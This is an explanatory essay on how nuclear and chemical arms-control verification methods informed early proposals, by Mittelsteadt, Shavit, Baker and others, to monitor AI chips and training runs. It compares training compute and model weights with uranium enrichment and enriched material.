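# How arms-control verification ideas entered early proposals to monitor AI computing, 2019 to 2023

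## What does arms-control verification consist of, and what would it have to check in AI?

Arms-control verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping to an agreement. States have done this for some sixty years, first for nuclear weapons and later for chemical ones, using methods that include formal reports, inspectors' visits, seals, cameras and satellites. Between 2019 and 2023, a small number of researchers asked whether governments could use the same methods to check compliance with rules on artificial intelligence, above all rules on training large models, which takes place on specialized processors in big data centers. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined the nuclear record to address this question. Whether the methods would work for AI depends on what they did in arms control and on what an inspector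 would find in a data center.

No verification system catches every breach, and experienced negotiators do not ask for one that does. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, cites a much-quoted standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Nitze held that if the other side exceeds a treaty's limits in a "militarily significant" way, one should be able to "detect such violation in time to respond effectively" and so deny it the benefit. Under this standard, verification can miss a trivial breach, but it fails if it discovers a large one too late for anyone to respond. Mittelsteadt adds a more modest goal, which is to discourage cheating. A government that cannot tell how likely discovery is may decide not to cheat, so even a method that falls short of Nitze's standard can be useful.

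Each state judges for itself which violations are significant and what chance of detection it can accept, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a report from a Vienna research center that draws on former treaty negotiators. These judgments change with the size of the arsenals. A state that hides 400 of 4,000 warheads gains much less than one that hides 10 of 100. If every state had disarmed, one or two hidden warheads might be decisive.

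### Correct and complete

Most verification starts from a declaration, a party's formal report of the items, sites or activities that an agreement covers. Inspectors check whether the declaration is correct by visiting the listed sites and counting what is there. They also need to check whether it is complete, meaning that the party has left nothing off. Even a perfect count at every declared site can't establish this, because the party may have other sites that it didn't list.

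Treaties differ in how much weight they put on correctness and completeness. The US-Russian agreements, as Mayhew and colleagues describe them, dealt mainly with correctness, that is, whether the missiles were of the declared number and type and at the declared bases. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, has to check both, though in practice it concentrated on declared sites until the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991. Checking completeness can require broad access. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, the IAEA had to establish that the country's account of its old program left nothing out. South Africa granted access "any time, anywhere", which few governments would offer, and the inspectors used it to reconstruct years of past activity.

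### The treaties, and which of them still operate

The broadest regime is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). The Additional Protocol, an agreement based on a 1997 model, gives the IAEA more information and wider access so that it can look for undeclared activity.

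The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, separately made treaties on their own arsenals. Their agreements of the 1970s relied only on satellites and other remote sensors for verification. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty added on-site inspections. It abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and Glaser (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification*, counts almost 2,700 destroyed missiles and about 850 inspections under it. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), in force from 1994 to 2009, limited long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads, and had a 74-page inspection protocol. New START followed in 2011 with simpler inspections and a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads on each side.

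Verification under New START stopped years before the treaty expired. The two governments halted inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*). In February 2023 Russia suspended both inspections and data exchanges, and the United States responded in kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a replacement. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, quotes Russia's foreign minister as saying that Russia will keep to the old limits as long as the United States does, but neither side may now inspect the other. On November 19 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement laid out no steps toward limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk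 Reduction*, 2026). The United States and Russia are left with older risk-reduction measures, including an agreement to give notice of missile launches (European Council on Foreign Relations, *From declaration to feasibility*).

The multilateral Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which is still in force, bans an entire class of weapons and sends international inspectors to chemical sites. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It leaves out underground tests because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many on-site inspections a full ban would need. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force. Its network of roughly 300 sensor stations already operates, but the on-site inspections it provides for cannot take place until the treaty enters into force.

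### The tools

Declarations can be detailed. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and launchers by type, number and location, and notified each other of movements to keep the lists current. They sent more than 25,000 such notifications over the life of the treaty, NPR (2026) reports. Every other verification tool either checks what a declaration says or covers something it leaves out.

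A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site to check that its declaration is correct. Under New START, teams visited missile, bomber and submarine bases, often at short notice so the host had no time to rearrange things. Before the pandemic, they made eighteen visits a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions that the negotiators agreed even on what inspectors could bring, down to flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape." Because the host is letting a rival's officers into a secret place, arms-control inspection rules tend to forbid whatever they do not expressly allow.

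Unlike a routine inspection, a challenge inspection starts when one state suspects another of a violation and demands a short-notice visit to a declared or undeclared site. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for both. Its routine visits mainly check that what members have reported about their facilities is correct. Because the list of reported facilities may be incomplete, a member can also request a challenge inspection where it suspects production at a place outside the regular schedule.

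A tag is a hard-to-copy identifier that shows an item is the one that was declared. New START used a simple version, giving every missile and bomber a unique identifier that inspectors could match to an entry in the database. Such a match is stronger evidence when the identifier is harder to put on a second object.

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container or a piece of equipment, but it does not keep anyone out. In 1967 an IAEA inspector fixed one to a valve at a nuclear fuel plant in West Valley, New York. An inspector who later found such a seal broken would know that the break needed explaining, but not yet what had happened.

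Tags and seals often support a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held an item and whether it stayed intact between two checks. The largest practical case is the Megatons to Megawatts program, which began in 1993. Russia diluted highly enriched uranium from its weapons stock into reactor fuel for American power stations, and the United States wanted assurance that the fuel came from weapons-grade material. Mayhew and colleagues describe how monitors checked this by combining custody documents, measurements and instruments on the dilution process, none of which would have been enough alone.

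Unattended monitoring uses cameras and sensors that inspectors install at a site and leave running between visits. It suits places where the items to be counted move while nobody is there, or where nobody can reach them. The Canadian CANDU reactor, for example, is refuelled while running, and inspectors cannot reach the fuel until it arrives in the spent-fuel pool. Whitlock explains in the *Brazilian Journal of Radiation Sciences* that designers therefore built monitors for fuel leaving the core, and counters for the fuel bundles, into the standard plant. The alternative is to post inspectors at the gate, as the United States did under the INF Treaty at a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia. An industrial X-ray machine there let them confirm that only a permitted type of missile came out.

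National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, used to check another state's compliance. For example, the American Vela satellites, in service from 1963 to 1984, carried light sensors to detect the flash of nuclear explosions banned by the Limited Test Ban Treaty. National technical means are the only tool on the list that a state can use without the other state's permission, although many treaties forbid the parties to obstruct them. They can detect only things that give off a signal at a distance or are big enough to photograph.

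### A training run as an inspector would meet it

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. At the start of training, the weights are close to random. The system takes a batch of examples, such as passages of text, makes a prediction for each, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process with the next batch. A large model needs an enormous number of these adjustments, and the developer spreads the work over thousands of AI chips, processors built for data centers and suited to this kind of arithmetic. A single chip usually holds only part of the model, so the chips must constantly exchange results over fast cables.

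Specialists measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. This is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the number of seconds they run. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second for sixty days (about 5.2 million seconds) perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Half as many chips would reach the same total in four months, so a count of chips means little without a record of how long they ran and what they were used for.

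An inspector at the site would find a large building with a heavy power supply, extensive cooling equipment, and rows of racks full of identical machines. Nothing visible accumulates over the weeks or months of the training run, because the product is a file. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and anyone with access can copy it.

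Baker gives examples, without endorsing them, of rules a treaty might use to forbid some training runs and allow others. Developers might have to stop training once a model reaches a set score on a test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Large models meant for autonomous weapons might need a form of training that makes unintended behavior less likely. Or any run above a compute threshold might require advance approval from an independent safety auditor. Under each of these rules, two runs could use the same hall and chips for two months and draw the same amount of electricity, yet one would be legal and the other a violation. The difference would lie in a test result, in the choice of training data and settings, or in whether an auditor had approved the run. An inspector could not see this difference from outside the building and could hardly see it from inside, because the chips carry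 out the same kinds of arithmetic in both cases and a person cannot tell what a model can do by reading its weights.

Mittelsteadt had already pointed out in 2021 that AI algorithms are hard to inspect because they leave "no obvious visible markers." He was writing about AI in military machines such as drones, where inspectors would have to determine whether software or a human controls a weapon, but the observation applies at least as well to a training run.

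A building's size and power supply, which can be observed from outside, limit the compute available there, so observers can rule out a small site as the location of a very large training run. They cannot tell from these limits how the compute is used. In sixty days, the 10,000 chips in the example could complete one run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP or a hundred runs of a hundredth that size, or they could do no training and answer paying customers' questions instead.

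For AI, correctness would mean that the declared chips did the declared work, and completeness that no other chips did undeclared work. Nitze's demand for detection in time to respond would be hard to meet, because the natural moment to intervene is before a training run ends. Afterwards, the weights may already be on a drive in another country. Mayhew and colleagues note that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention generally make no more than three regular visits in ten years. On that schedule, a two-month run could begin and end without an inspector entering the building, so the evidence would have to come from records or devices left on site.

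## Who brought these ideas into AI proposals between 2019 and 2023?

The first researchers who looked to nuclear treaties for lessons about AI were concerned with weapons rather than training runs. In 2019, Matthijs Maas published *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* in *Contemporary Security Policy*, offering three lessons from nuclear weapons. When Baker reviewed the field in 2023, he listed Maas among the researchers who had used nuclear arms control as a case study for AI, but he found no earlier work that looked closely at how verification worked under the treaties.

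### Company claims and military drones

In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) took a broader view of verification, setting out ten ways for AI developers to back up what they say about their own systems. Its 59 authors came from companies, universities and think tanks, and the work grew out of a workshop held the year before. The paper called for "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that outsiders could test against evidence. A user might want to know whether a translation service really protects confidential documents, and a regulator might want to trace what led a self-driving car to crash. In another example, which is closer to a treaty, a developer wants to check that its competitors will follow good practice instead of cutting corners. Rival states negotiating limits on missiles are in much the same position.

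The report has an appendix on arms control, but some of the precedents in its main text come from industrial safety. The authors argue that people trust airliners because of the laws, technology and institutions behind them, not because of the manufacturers' publicity. They recommend audit trails (logs of how a system was built and run), citing the flight recorder and a safety standard that nuclear power plants, among others, have to meet.

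Computing hardware is one of the report's three headings, alongside institutions and software. Brundage and colleagues recommend that industry and academia develop security features for AI chips, that at least one AI lab measure in great detail the computing power used by a single project, and that governments pay for computing so that academics can test companies' claims. They also suggest that hardware could help an organization show how it uses its general-purpose computers, which is close to what later authors wanted hardware to do. But a lab that measures one of its own projects and publishes the figure has only made a declaration. No inspector checks the figure, and it doesn't cover the lab's other projects, so it would be weak evidence that the declaration is correct and no evidence that it is complete.

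Writing for a Georgetown University research center in February 2021, Mittelsteadt used "verification" as treaty negotiators do. He noted that computer scientists use the word for analyzing whether software behaves as expected, and he set that meaning aside. A treaty on military drones might require that a human decide when they fire, so he asked whether a drone contains AI and, if so, which functions the AI could control.

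Mittelsteadt took the idea of visits by outside inspectors from arms control. A drone consists of subsystems, such as navigation, fuel management and weapons release, and he argues that inspectors need to see only the ones that matter to the rule. Many experts had assumed that inspectors would have to read all of a drone's software, since AI could be in any part they had not seen, and no military is likely to allow that. Mittelsteadt calls the open subsystems verification zones and the closed ones quarantine zones, and he has inspectors presume that AI controls everything in a quarantine zone. They then trace where the weapons subsystem gets its orders. They can confirm that a human is in charge if every order to fire comes from a human operator through open subsystems and none can come from a quarantine zone.

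Engineers could keep the zones apart by leaving out any physical connection between them, or by routing all instructions through a checkpoint, a piece of software short enough for an inspector to read. The checkpoint might let a navigation AI pass target coordinates to the weapons subsystem but stop it from sending the order to fire. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that existing drones are not built this way, but he takes encouragement from the years of work the United States had put into meeting its obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That precedent supports his case less than he suggests, because the United States was getting rid of its chemical weapons, while his scheme asks militaries to redesign weapons they intend to keep, and perhaps to accept slower ones, to allow inspection.

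Inspectors could also look for AI chips instead of examining software. If the weapons subsystem has no AI chip and no link to one, AI probably does not control it. Inspectors would look for chips that run a finished model in the field rather than chips that train one. Mittelsteadt relied on a McKinsey forecast that within five years 70 percent of the chips in AI systems would be of a type used only for AI, which inspectors could recognize. He calls the method blunt and suggests it for a first pass, because ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and may be enough for a small drone.

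An inspection result can go out of date within minutes, since the owner can load new software as soon as the inspectors leave. Mittelsteadt therefore adds tools for the time between visits, including the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. Even a small change to the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work out the contents from the hash. Inspectors could keep the hash of a drone's code without learning the code, compute it again on the next visit, and compare the two. A device on the drone might also do this continually and broadcast the result. The hash would then do for software roughly what a seal does for a container. Mittelsteadt rightly considers the risk of someone breaking the hash function remote. An owner could cheat much more easily by presenting the old code for hashing while the drone runs something else, and a matching hash cannot rule that out.

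His other tools are less mature. A developer could scramble its code so that it still runs but nobody can read it, and inspectors could keep the scrambled version for comparison. But the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, estimated at the time that an attacker needed only about a day to undo the best scrambling. Inspectors could also attach a sensor to the drone to record the faint electromagnetic radiation that its electronics give off as they process code. The signal is too garbled to reveal the code, which protects the owner's secrets, but an unfamiliar pattern would show that something had changed. In DARPA-funded research on a nearly identical idea, the sensors detected malware more than 99 percent of the time. Mittelsteadt infers that inspectors could detect violations "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt". That goes well beyond the result, because the researchers were looking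 for malware, not for changes in what an AI controls. He also lists aging chips, power lines and radar jamming as things that could alter the signal.

In 2021 Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe published *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. States never adopted the plan, so its history can help explain why governments accept or refuse such control, but there were no inspections to study. Baker refers readers to the study for a general discussion of where the comparison between nuclear technology and AI holds and where it fails.

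In October 2022, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, published *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. They examined attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient bans on poison to recent treaties, to understand why some had succeeded. They concluded that states must want the restraint and that it must be feasible. Whether states want it depends on how useful the weapon is compared with how horrible or destabilizing it seems. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply and verify one another's compliance, and how many states have to join.

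CNAS treats verification as one of several conditions for a successful agreement. It argues that verification requires enough transparency, which may come from a formal inspection regime but sometimes comes from ordinary intelligence work. It also explains that states resist this transparency because the information that reassures a rival may also reveal weaknesses in their own forces. CNAS considers a complete ban on military AI probably infeasible, but limits on particular uses possible. Its analysis is helpful for judging whether an agreement has a chance, but Mittelsteadt offers more practical guidance for inspecting a drone.

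### Why attention moved to chips

The target of verification changed in March 2023, when *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed monitoring the chips used to train large language models to verify compliance with rules on that training. Shavit credits a 2018 paper by Tim Hwang with drawing attention to computing power as a way to control AI, and Brundage and colleagues had already asked labs to measure it. Shavit's system would let a government use computing power to check whether a company or another government was following the rules.

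Code and data, like weights, are hard to track because a developer can copy them, send them abroad, or keep them on a machine that no inspector knows about. Mittelsteadt had pointed out that even an inspector who obtained the code might not be able to interpret it. Baker says only briefly that algorithms and data are harder to track than chips, but his paper and Shavit's are both based on this difference.

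Chips are physical objects, and a large training run needs many specialized ones. Gaming chips are a poor substitute because they exchange data too slowly. Shavit compares the Nvidia H100, a data-center chip that can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighboring chips, to a gaming card that can exchange 64. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips at the level of miniaturization that efficient training requires. The specialized chips are expensive and need a lot of power and cooling, so most buyers are data-center operators, who are well placed to keep records of what they own.

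Shavit also favors checking a model's training for privacy reasons. Anyone who has a finished model's weights can run it on consumer hardware, so to enforce rules on its use, a government would have to watch what citizens do on their own computers. Shavit rejects this on ethical grounds. Checking training instead keeps inspectors in large facilities.

Mittelsteadt's proposal also had inspectors look for chips, but in that case finding an AI chip in a drone's weapons subsystem was itself evidence of a possible violation. The presence of chips in a data center is not, so tracking them, though easy, gives a verifier only part of the information needed.

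The change of target also had a drawback. Shavit says that his framework does not cover small-scale training, and one of his examples of the harm that small models can do is image recognition for terrorists' autonomous drones. A military drone of the kind Mittelsteadt wanted to inspect could also run on a model too small for Shavit's system to detect. The later proposals address a different problem, the training of the largest models, and do not advance Mittelsteadt's question of who or what fires a drone's weapons.

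### Two papers from the spring of 2023

Shavit's system has three parts. On the chip, firmware (the chip's built-in software) would save a weight snapshot at random moments, copying whatever part of a model the chip is holding, and record its hash. At the data center, the developer, whom Shavit calls the Prover, would keep a training transcript with the data, settings and intermediate weights of each run. The inspecting party, the Verifier, would check that the training described in the transcript produces the snapshots and follows the rules. In the supply chain, governments would track each chip from the factory to its owner and list it in a directory, so that the Verifier could pick chips at random to examine. Shavit uses a formula to calculate how many. The system needs all three parts because the Verifier can't interpret a snapshot without its transcript, and even a perfect set of transcripts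 wouldn't cover chips the Verifier doesn't know about.

Such a system could check other rules besides a cap on size. A transcript would show the total training compute, whether the training data included code for cyberattacks, how much of the training used a particular method, and how the finished model scores on agreed tests. Shavit has in mind both a government overseeing companies on its own territory and states overseeing one another. He assumes that the Prover will break a rule if it can still appear to comply, and that it may have the help of a state's hackers.

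He discusses arms control only briefly. He compares the problem with that of uranium, which the same centrifuges can enrich for power stations or bombs, and presents the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA as states' solution. He cites Russia's acceptance of American missile inspections under the START treaties as evidence that countries will accept strict monitoring when they benefit from it. Most of his methods come from other fields. His method for checking transcripts develops proof of learning, an idea from computer security that lets someone show they trained a particular model. He says the chip directory would extend what the United States already does to enforce its export controls, which had denied China the most powerful chips since October 2022. He hoped that reliable verification might allow governments to relax such controls.

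Baker's paper, which followed in April, also considers rules on training that uses thousands of specialized chips, but most of its pages cover nuclear verification, including nonproliferation, the US-Russian limits and the test bans. He even describes inspectors tipping cans of nuclear material to test their weight. From this record he argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable obstacles to AI verification would be no worse than ones that states have already overcome.

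An appendix shows how inspectors might keep accounts of AI chips. Baker lists the ways a state could cheat, such as understating a factory's output, hiding chips in an unlisted room of a data center, or claiming to have melted down chips that it kept. He matches these with methods that mostly have close counterparts in nuclear verification, such as video surveillance, monitored exits and checks of a building against its floor plan. He offers the scheme to show that tested methods could work, not as a policy suggestion, and he says that accurate accounts of chips would help but would not be enough.

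Baker, who studies treaties, cites the computer scientist Shavit to show that verifying what chips have been used for may be technically feasible. Shavit in turn cites Baker's paper, then still unpublished, for the point that governments could monitor chip production much as the IAEA monitors the production of nuclear fuel. This division of labor was sensible, but it means that the two papers do not independently confirm each other. Shavit describes his contribution as isolating a set of open problems whose solution would make the system work. One of them is how to tell a genuine training transcript from a forged one, for which researchers had rules of thumb but no proven method. Baker's optimism about the technical side depends on someone solving these problems, and he says that more research is necessary.

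Baker did most of the research as an independent contractor with OpenAI's policy research team, and he notes that the views in the paper are not necessarily the company's. OpenAI trains large models, so inspectors would visit it if such rules came into force. This connection matters less for the historical part of the paper, which rests on treaty texts and published histories that anyone can consult. Baker also received comments from John Carlson, whose writings on IAEA safeguards the paper cites several times.

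The people involved knew one another's work well. Dafoe and Scharre were both among the 59 people who wrote the 2020 report, before they wrote about the Baruch Plan and the history of arms control. Jade Leung, another of the 59, advised Baker throughout his research, starting with his choice of question. Miles Brundage commented on drafts by both Mittelsteadt and Shavit, and Shavit also thanks Leung and Baker. A small group can develop an idea quickly, and this one went from an appendix to a detailed design in three years. But the group's agreement that arms control was the right place to look is weaker evidence than if its members had reached that conclusion separately. In 2023 there were also public calls for an "IAEA for AI", though the phrase doesn't specify what inspectors would measure.

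### What makes a borrowing careful

Arms-control terms are easy to borrow, and by 2023 many AI proposals used "declarations", "inspections", "audits" and "verification", with different meanings. Mittelsteadt used "verification" in its treaty sense. Brundage and colleagues used it for any evidence that makes a developer's claim more or less likely, and distinguished this from formal verification, a mathematical proof that a technical claim is true under stated assumptions. Someone who read that an AI system was "verified" could reasonably understand the word in any of these three senses.

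An author has adapted an arms-control practice carefully if they explain what it did in its original field, why it worked there, and what would make it work in AI. In environmental sampling, for example, IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces in a building with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of nuclear material that the state has not explained. The method works because centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles, some of which travel well beyond the machine. Baker looked for something similar in AI and found no obvious equivalent, so he lists sampling among the differences between the two fields. He was right not to borrow the practice, because a proposal for "environmental sampling of data centers" that named no substance to sample would have sounded just as authoritative without giving inspectors anything to look for.

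The same questions help in judging precedents that are only partly relevant. American inspectors could count Russian missiles under START because a missile is large, carries a number and doesn't become something else between visits. A chip also has a number and remains a chip, so the START inspections are a reasonable model for checking who owns which chips, but a poor one for checking what a chip computed last month, because the inspectors never had to find out how a missile had been used. Shavit cites START only to show that states sometimes accept strict monitoring, and the example supports that point.

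Some authors choose an analogy because their readers already know it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concentrates on nuclear arms control partly because ideas about deterrence offer "shared intuitions within the AI community". It acknowledges that chemical weapons treaties and telecommunications standards also offer insights, but leaves them aside to keep its argument coherent. A familiar analogy is a fair way to explain why a problem is serious, but it gives no reason to believe that any particular method of inspection would work on a server.

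Nuclear arms control offers little help with the most important part of the task, which is detecting a violation from limited access to source code, chips or models. Baker observes that inspectors under nuclear treaties have never had to do this, and he finds no obvious precedent for it. Anyone who proposes a tamper-proof log or a sealed chip must therefore look to computer security for evidence that it would work. This is difficult because, as Shavit notes, hardware specialists generally accept that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its built-in protections.

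## Is a training run like uranium enrichment, and are model weights like weapons?

Shavit bases his case for monitoring AI chips on a comparison with uranium. Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power stations need about 5 percent, and bomb designers prefer about 93. The same centrifuges can make both, although Shavit notes that bomb-grade uranium requires running them longer and connecting them differently. He argues that in a data center, training a socially useful model and training one for criminals differ at most in their code and data.

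The physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that a centrifuge spins uranium gas at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more. The slightly heavier uranium-238 moves toward the wall, and the gas near the middle, now a little richer in uranium-235, goes on to the next machine. One centrifuge separates very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them.

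The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, says in *Uranium Enrichment* that weapons uranium would have to come from plants specially designed to enrich it to at least 90 percent. Shavit can still be right about the machines, since the same centrifuges can be arranged differently in different plants, but the arrangement matters to inspectors. States must report the design of their nuclear plants to the IAEA, which checks it during and after construction, so inspectors can compare an altered plant with its reported design. A data center, by contrast, can switch to forbidden training without being altered.

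### Why copying moves the checks to production

According to Baker, the IAEA typically inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on the type, at intervals meant to let inspectors detect a diversion before anyone could finish a weapon. They don't have to catch uranium at the moment of enrichment because a given kilogram can be in only one place, so 25 kilograms taken from a store will be missing at the next count.

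Copying a model leaves the original file in place, so nothing goes missing. Shavit warns that such copying would be undetectable, so he proposes checks "upstream", on the training that creates the weights. His proposal does not cover the spread of finished models.

Because model weights can be copied without detection, it is important to catch a forbidden run before it ends. Yet Shavit's main calculation is for detecting a run within a set period afterwards, thirty days in his example. As a remedy, he mentions setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the forbidden size and sampling chips continually. By his own reasoning about copying, that should be the normal procedure. It would also require more sampling, because a smaller run uses fewer chips or less time and so is harder to find. Detection afterwards would not undo the violation, though it could still deter a government that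 fears exposure.

### Chips match centrifuges, and weights match the uranium

The comparison is easier to judge when each step of making a bomb stands beside its nearest counterpart in AI.

| Nuclear weapons | Nearest counterpart in AI | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore | Training data | Developers can copy data and use it again |
| Centrifuge | AI chip | A chip can switch to forbidden work without any change to the plant |
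| Separative work (the effort of sorting the two kinds of uranium) | Training compute | Better training methods reduce the compute needed for the same result |
| Enriched uranium | Weights | Anyone with access can copy weights |
| Warhead | A model in harmful use, such as a cyberweapon | Someone who has the weights may have little left to build |

Model weights are thus more like bomb material than finished bombs, although turning the material into a weapon takes less work in AI. A state with enough enriched uranium still has to build a bomb, and Holdren says respectable estimates of how long this would take Iran range from a month to a year. Someone who obtains a dangerous model may only have to load it onto a computer.

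Baker gives two reasons why the IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium. Getting them is the hardest step in making a bomb, since design and assembly are relatively simple, and they are unusually easy to track because they are rare and give off radiation. Nuclear inspectors can therefore track the dangerous product itself, whereas in AI that product is a file, and inspectors would have to track the machine that made it.

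Inspectors would consequently learn less from accounting for a state's chips than from accounting for its uranium. If they account for all of the uranium, they know that none of it has gone into weapons, but if they account for all of the chips, they know only how much training the state could have done. Baker proposes to adapt the methods of nuclear material accounting to chips, and those methods may well carry over despite this limit.

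The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a closer precedent for counting machines. It called for the IAEA to monitor the places where Iran made centrifuges and stored surplus ones, as well as the usual nuclear material. Baker describes these measures as unusual, and nearly all of the deal's special monitoring was due to expire after 10 to 25 years. Proposals to count AI chips therefore resemble an exceptional arrangement with one distrusted state more than they do ordinary safeguards.

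It is also hard to tell an enrichment plant's purpose from its capacity alone. Engineers measure that capacity in separative work units (SWU) per year. By Holdren's figures, a large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year, which some 2,900 modern centrifuges can supply. The same machines could enrich enough uranium for about fifteen simple bombs a year, or twice as many of a more efficient design. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran had an estimated 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. That was too little to fuel its one power reactor but enough, even at the lower figure, for about six simple bombs a year.

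Similarly, a company with 100,000 chips used mostly to answer customers' questions could divert a tenth of them to training for sixty days and complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP without changing the number of chips it declares.

### How much of the work comes before the forbidden part?

Separative work follows a formula, which the Federation of American Scientists gives in *Uranium Production*. A plant takes in F kilograms of uranium (the feed) and turns it into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, known as tails. If x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each, the work is

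SWU = P·V(x_product) + W·V(x_tails) − F·V(x_feed)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)).

V measures how well sorted a mixture is. It is zero when the two kinds of uranium are present in equal amounts and grows as the mixture gets closer to being purely one kind. Its value is 4.87 for natural uranium at 0.711 percent uranium-235, 5.77 for tails at 0.3 percent, 2.78 for reactor fuel at 4.5 percent, and 1.76 for weapons uranium at 90 percent.

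To make one kilogram of 90 percent uranium, a plant needs about 218 kilograms of natural uranium. It can do the job in two stages:

| Stage | Uranium going in | Uranium coming out | Separative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural to 4.5 percent | 218 kg | 21.4 kg | 133 SWU |
| 4.5 to 90 percent | 21.4 kg | 1 kg | 60 SWU |

The first stage, which produces reactor fuel, takes 133 of the 193 units of work needed to make bomb material, or 69 percent. Most of the effort goes into removing uranium-238, and the first stage removes about ten times as much material as the second. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that about 90 percent of the work is done once uranium is enriched to 20 percent, and Holdren puts the share at 97 percent for the 60 percent uranium that Iran had accumulated by 2025.

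A developer who trains a permitted AI model might also have done most of the work needed to train a forbidden one. Developers usually start by pre-training a base model to predict text from a very large collection. They then improve it by fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Suppose a treaty allows the base model but forbids training that would make it good at cyberattacks. If pre-training took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the forbidden training would take another 10²⁴, the developer has done 95 percent of the computation before breaking any rule. If the forbidden training would take as much compute as pre-training, the figure is 50 percent.

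No equivalent of V(x) settles which case applies. The answer depends on the skill, the training method and the base model, and leading companies seldom publish how they divide their compute. Developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning since Shavit wrote, which suggests that the later stages can now be a substantial part of the total. But the compute needed to make a general model good at many tasks is a poor guide to the compute needed to give it one dangerous skill. Shavit observes that developers can often achieve a single narrow capability with far less compute, and his system leaves out small-scale training, which includes fine-tuning existing large models.

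Nuclear safeguards deal with the head start by also covering permitted material, such as reactor fuel. Shavit's scheme would similarly cover some permitted runs, because developers would have to supply a training transcript for every run found on a sampled chip, including small ones. He also foresees that a developer might report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, he would require every run to begin from random weights produced by a known procedure, so that inspectors could confirm that it did not continue an earlier one.

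That requirement works less well for a developer who legitimately starts from someone else's published model, because the starting weights are not random and the developer may have no transcript of the training that produced them. A compute limit would have to count the original training as well as the new, which would require a record of the earlier models each model was built from. The nuclear equivalent would be if anyone could obtain reactor fuel for free, with 69 percent of the enrichment already done.

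### A limit that loses its meaning over time

Uranium does not become usable in a weapon at one exact point either, and "weapons-grade" marks a point on a continuous scale of enrichment. Holdren says that a bomb becomes theoretically possible at about 20 percent, although it would require an impractical amount of uranium. Material at 60 percent works in a bomb, but replacing 93 percent uranium with the same mass of it in a simple implosion bomb reduces the explosive yield to about a quarter. Physicists can still calculate what a given mass at a given enrichment could do, so negotiators know what they are conceding when they choose a limit.

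Nobody can do the same calculation for training compute. More compute generally produces a more capable model, but Shavit concedes that researchers cannot yet reliably predict specific capabilities from the amount of compute used. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if inspectors proved beyond doubt that a model took fewer than a set number of operations to train, governments would still need a separate analysis to know whether that limit addressed the danger.

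The compute needed for a given capability also falls as researchers find better training methods, whereas the separative work needed for a given level of enrichment does not. Holdren explains that separative work depends only on the concentrations of uranium going in and coming out, not on the machine used. Iran's oldest centrifuges each managed about 1 SWU a year and a modern commercial machine manages 50, so far fewer modern machines can do the same job, but a kilogram of 93 percent uranium takes 202 SWU with either. Weapon designers can use less material, since an implosion bomb needs about half as much as a gun-type one, but they cannot reduce the work that goes into each kilogram.

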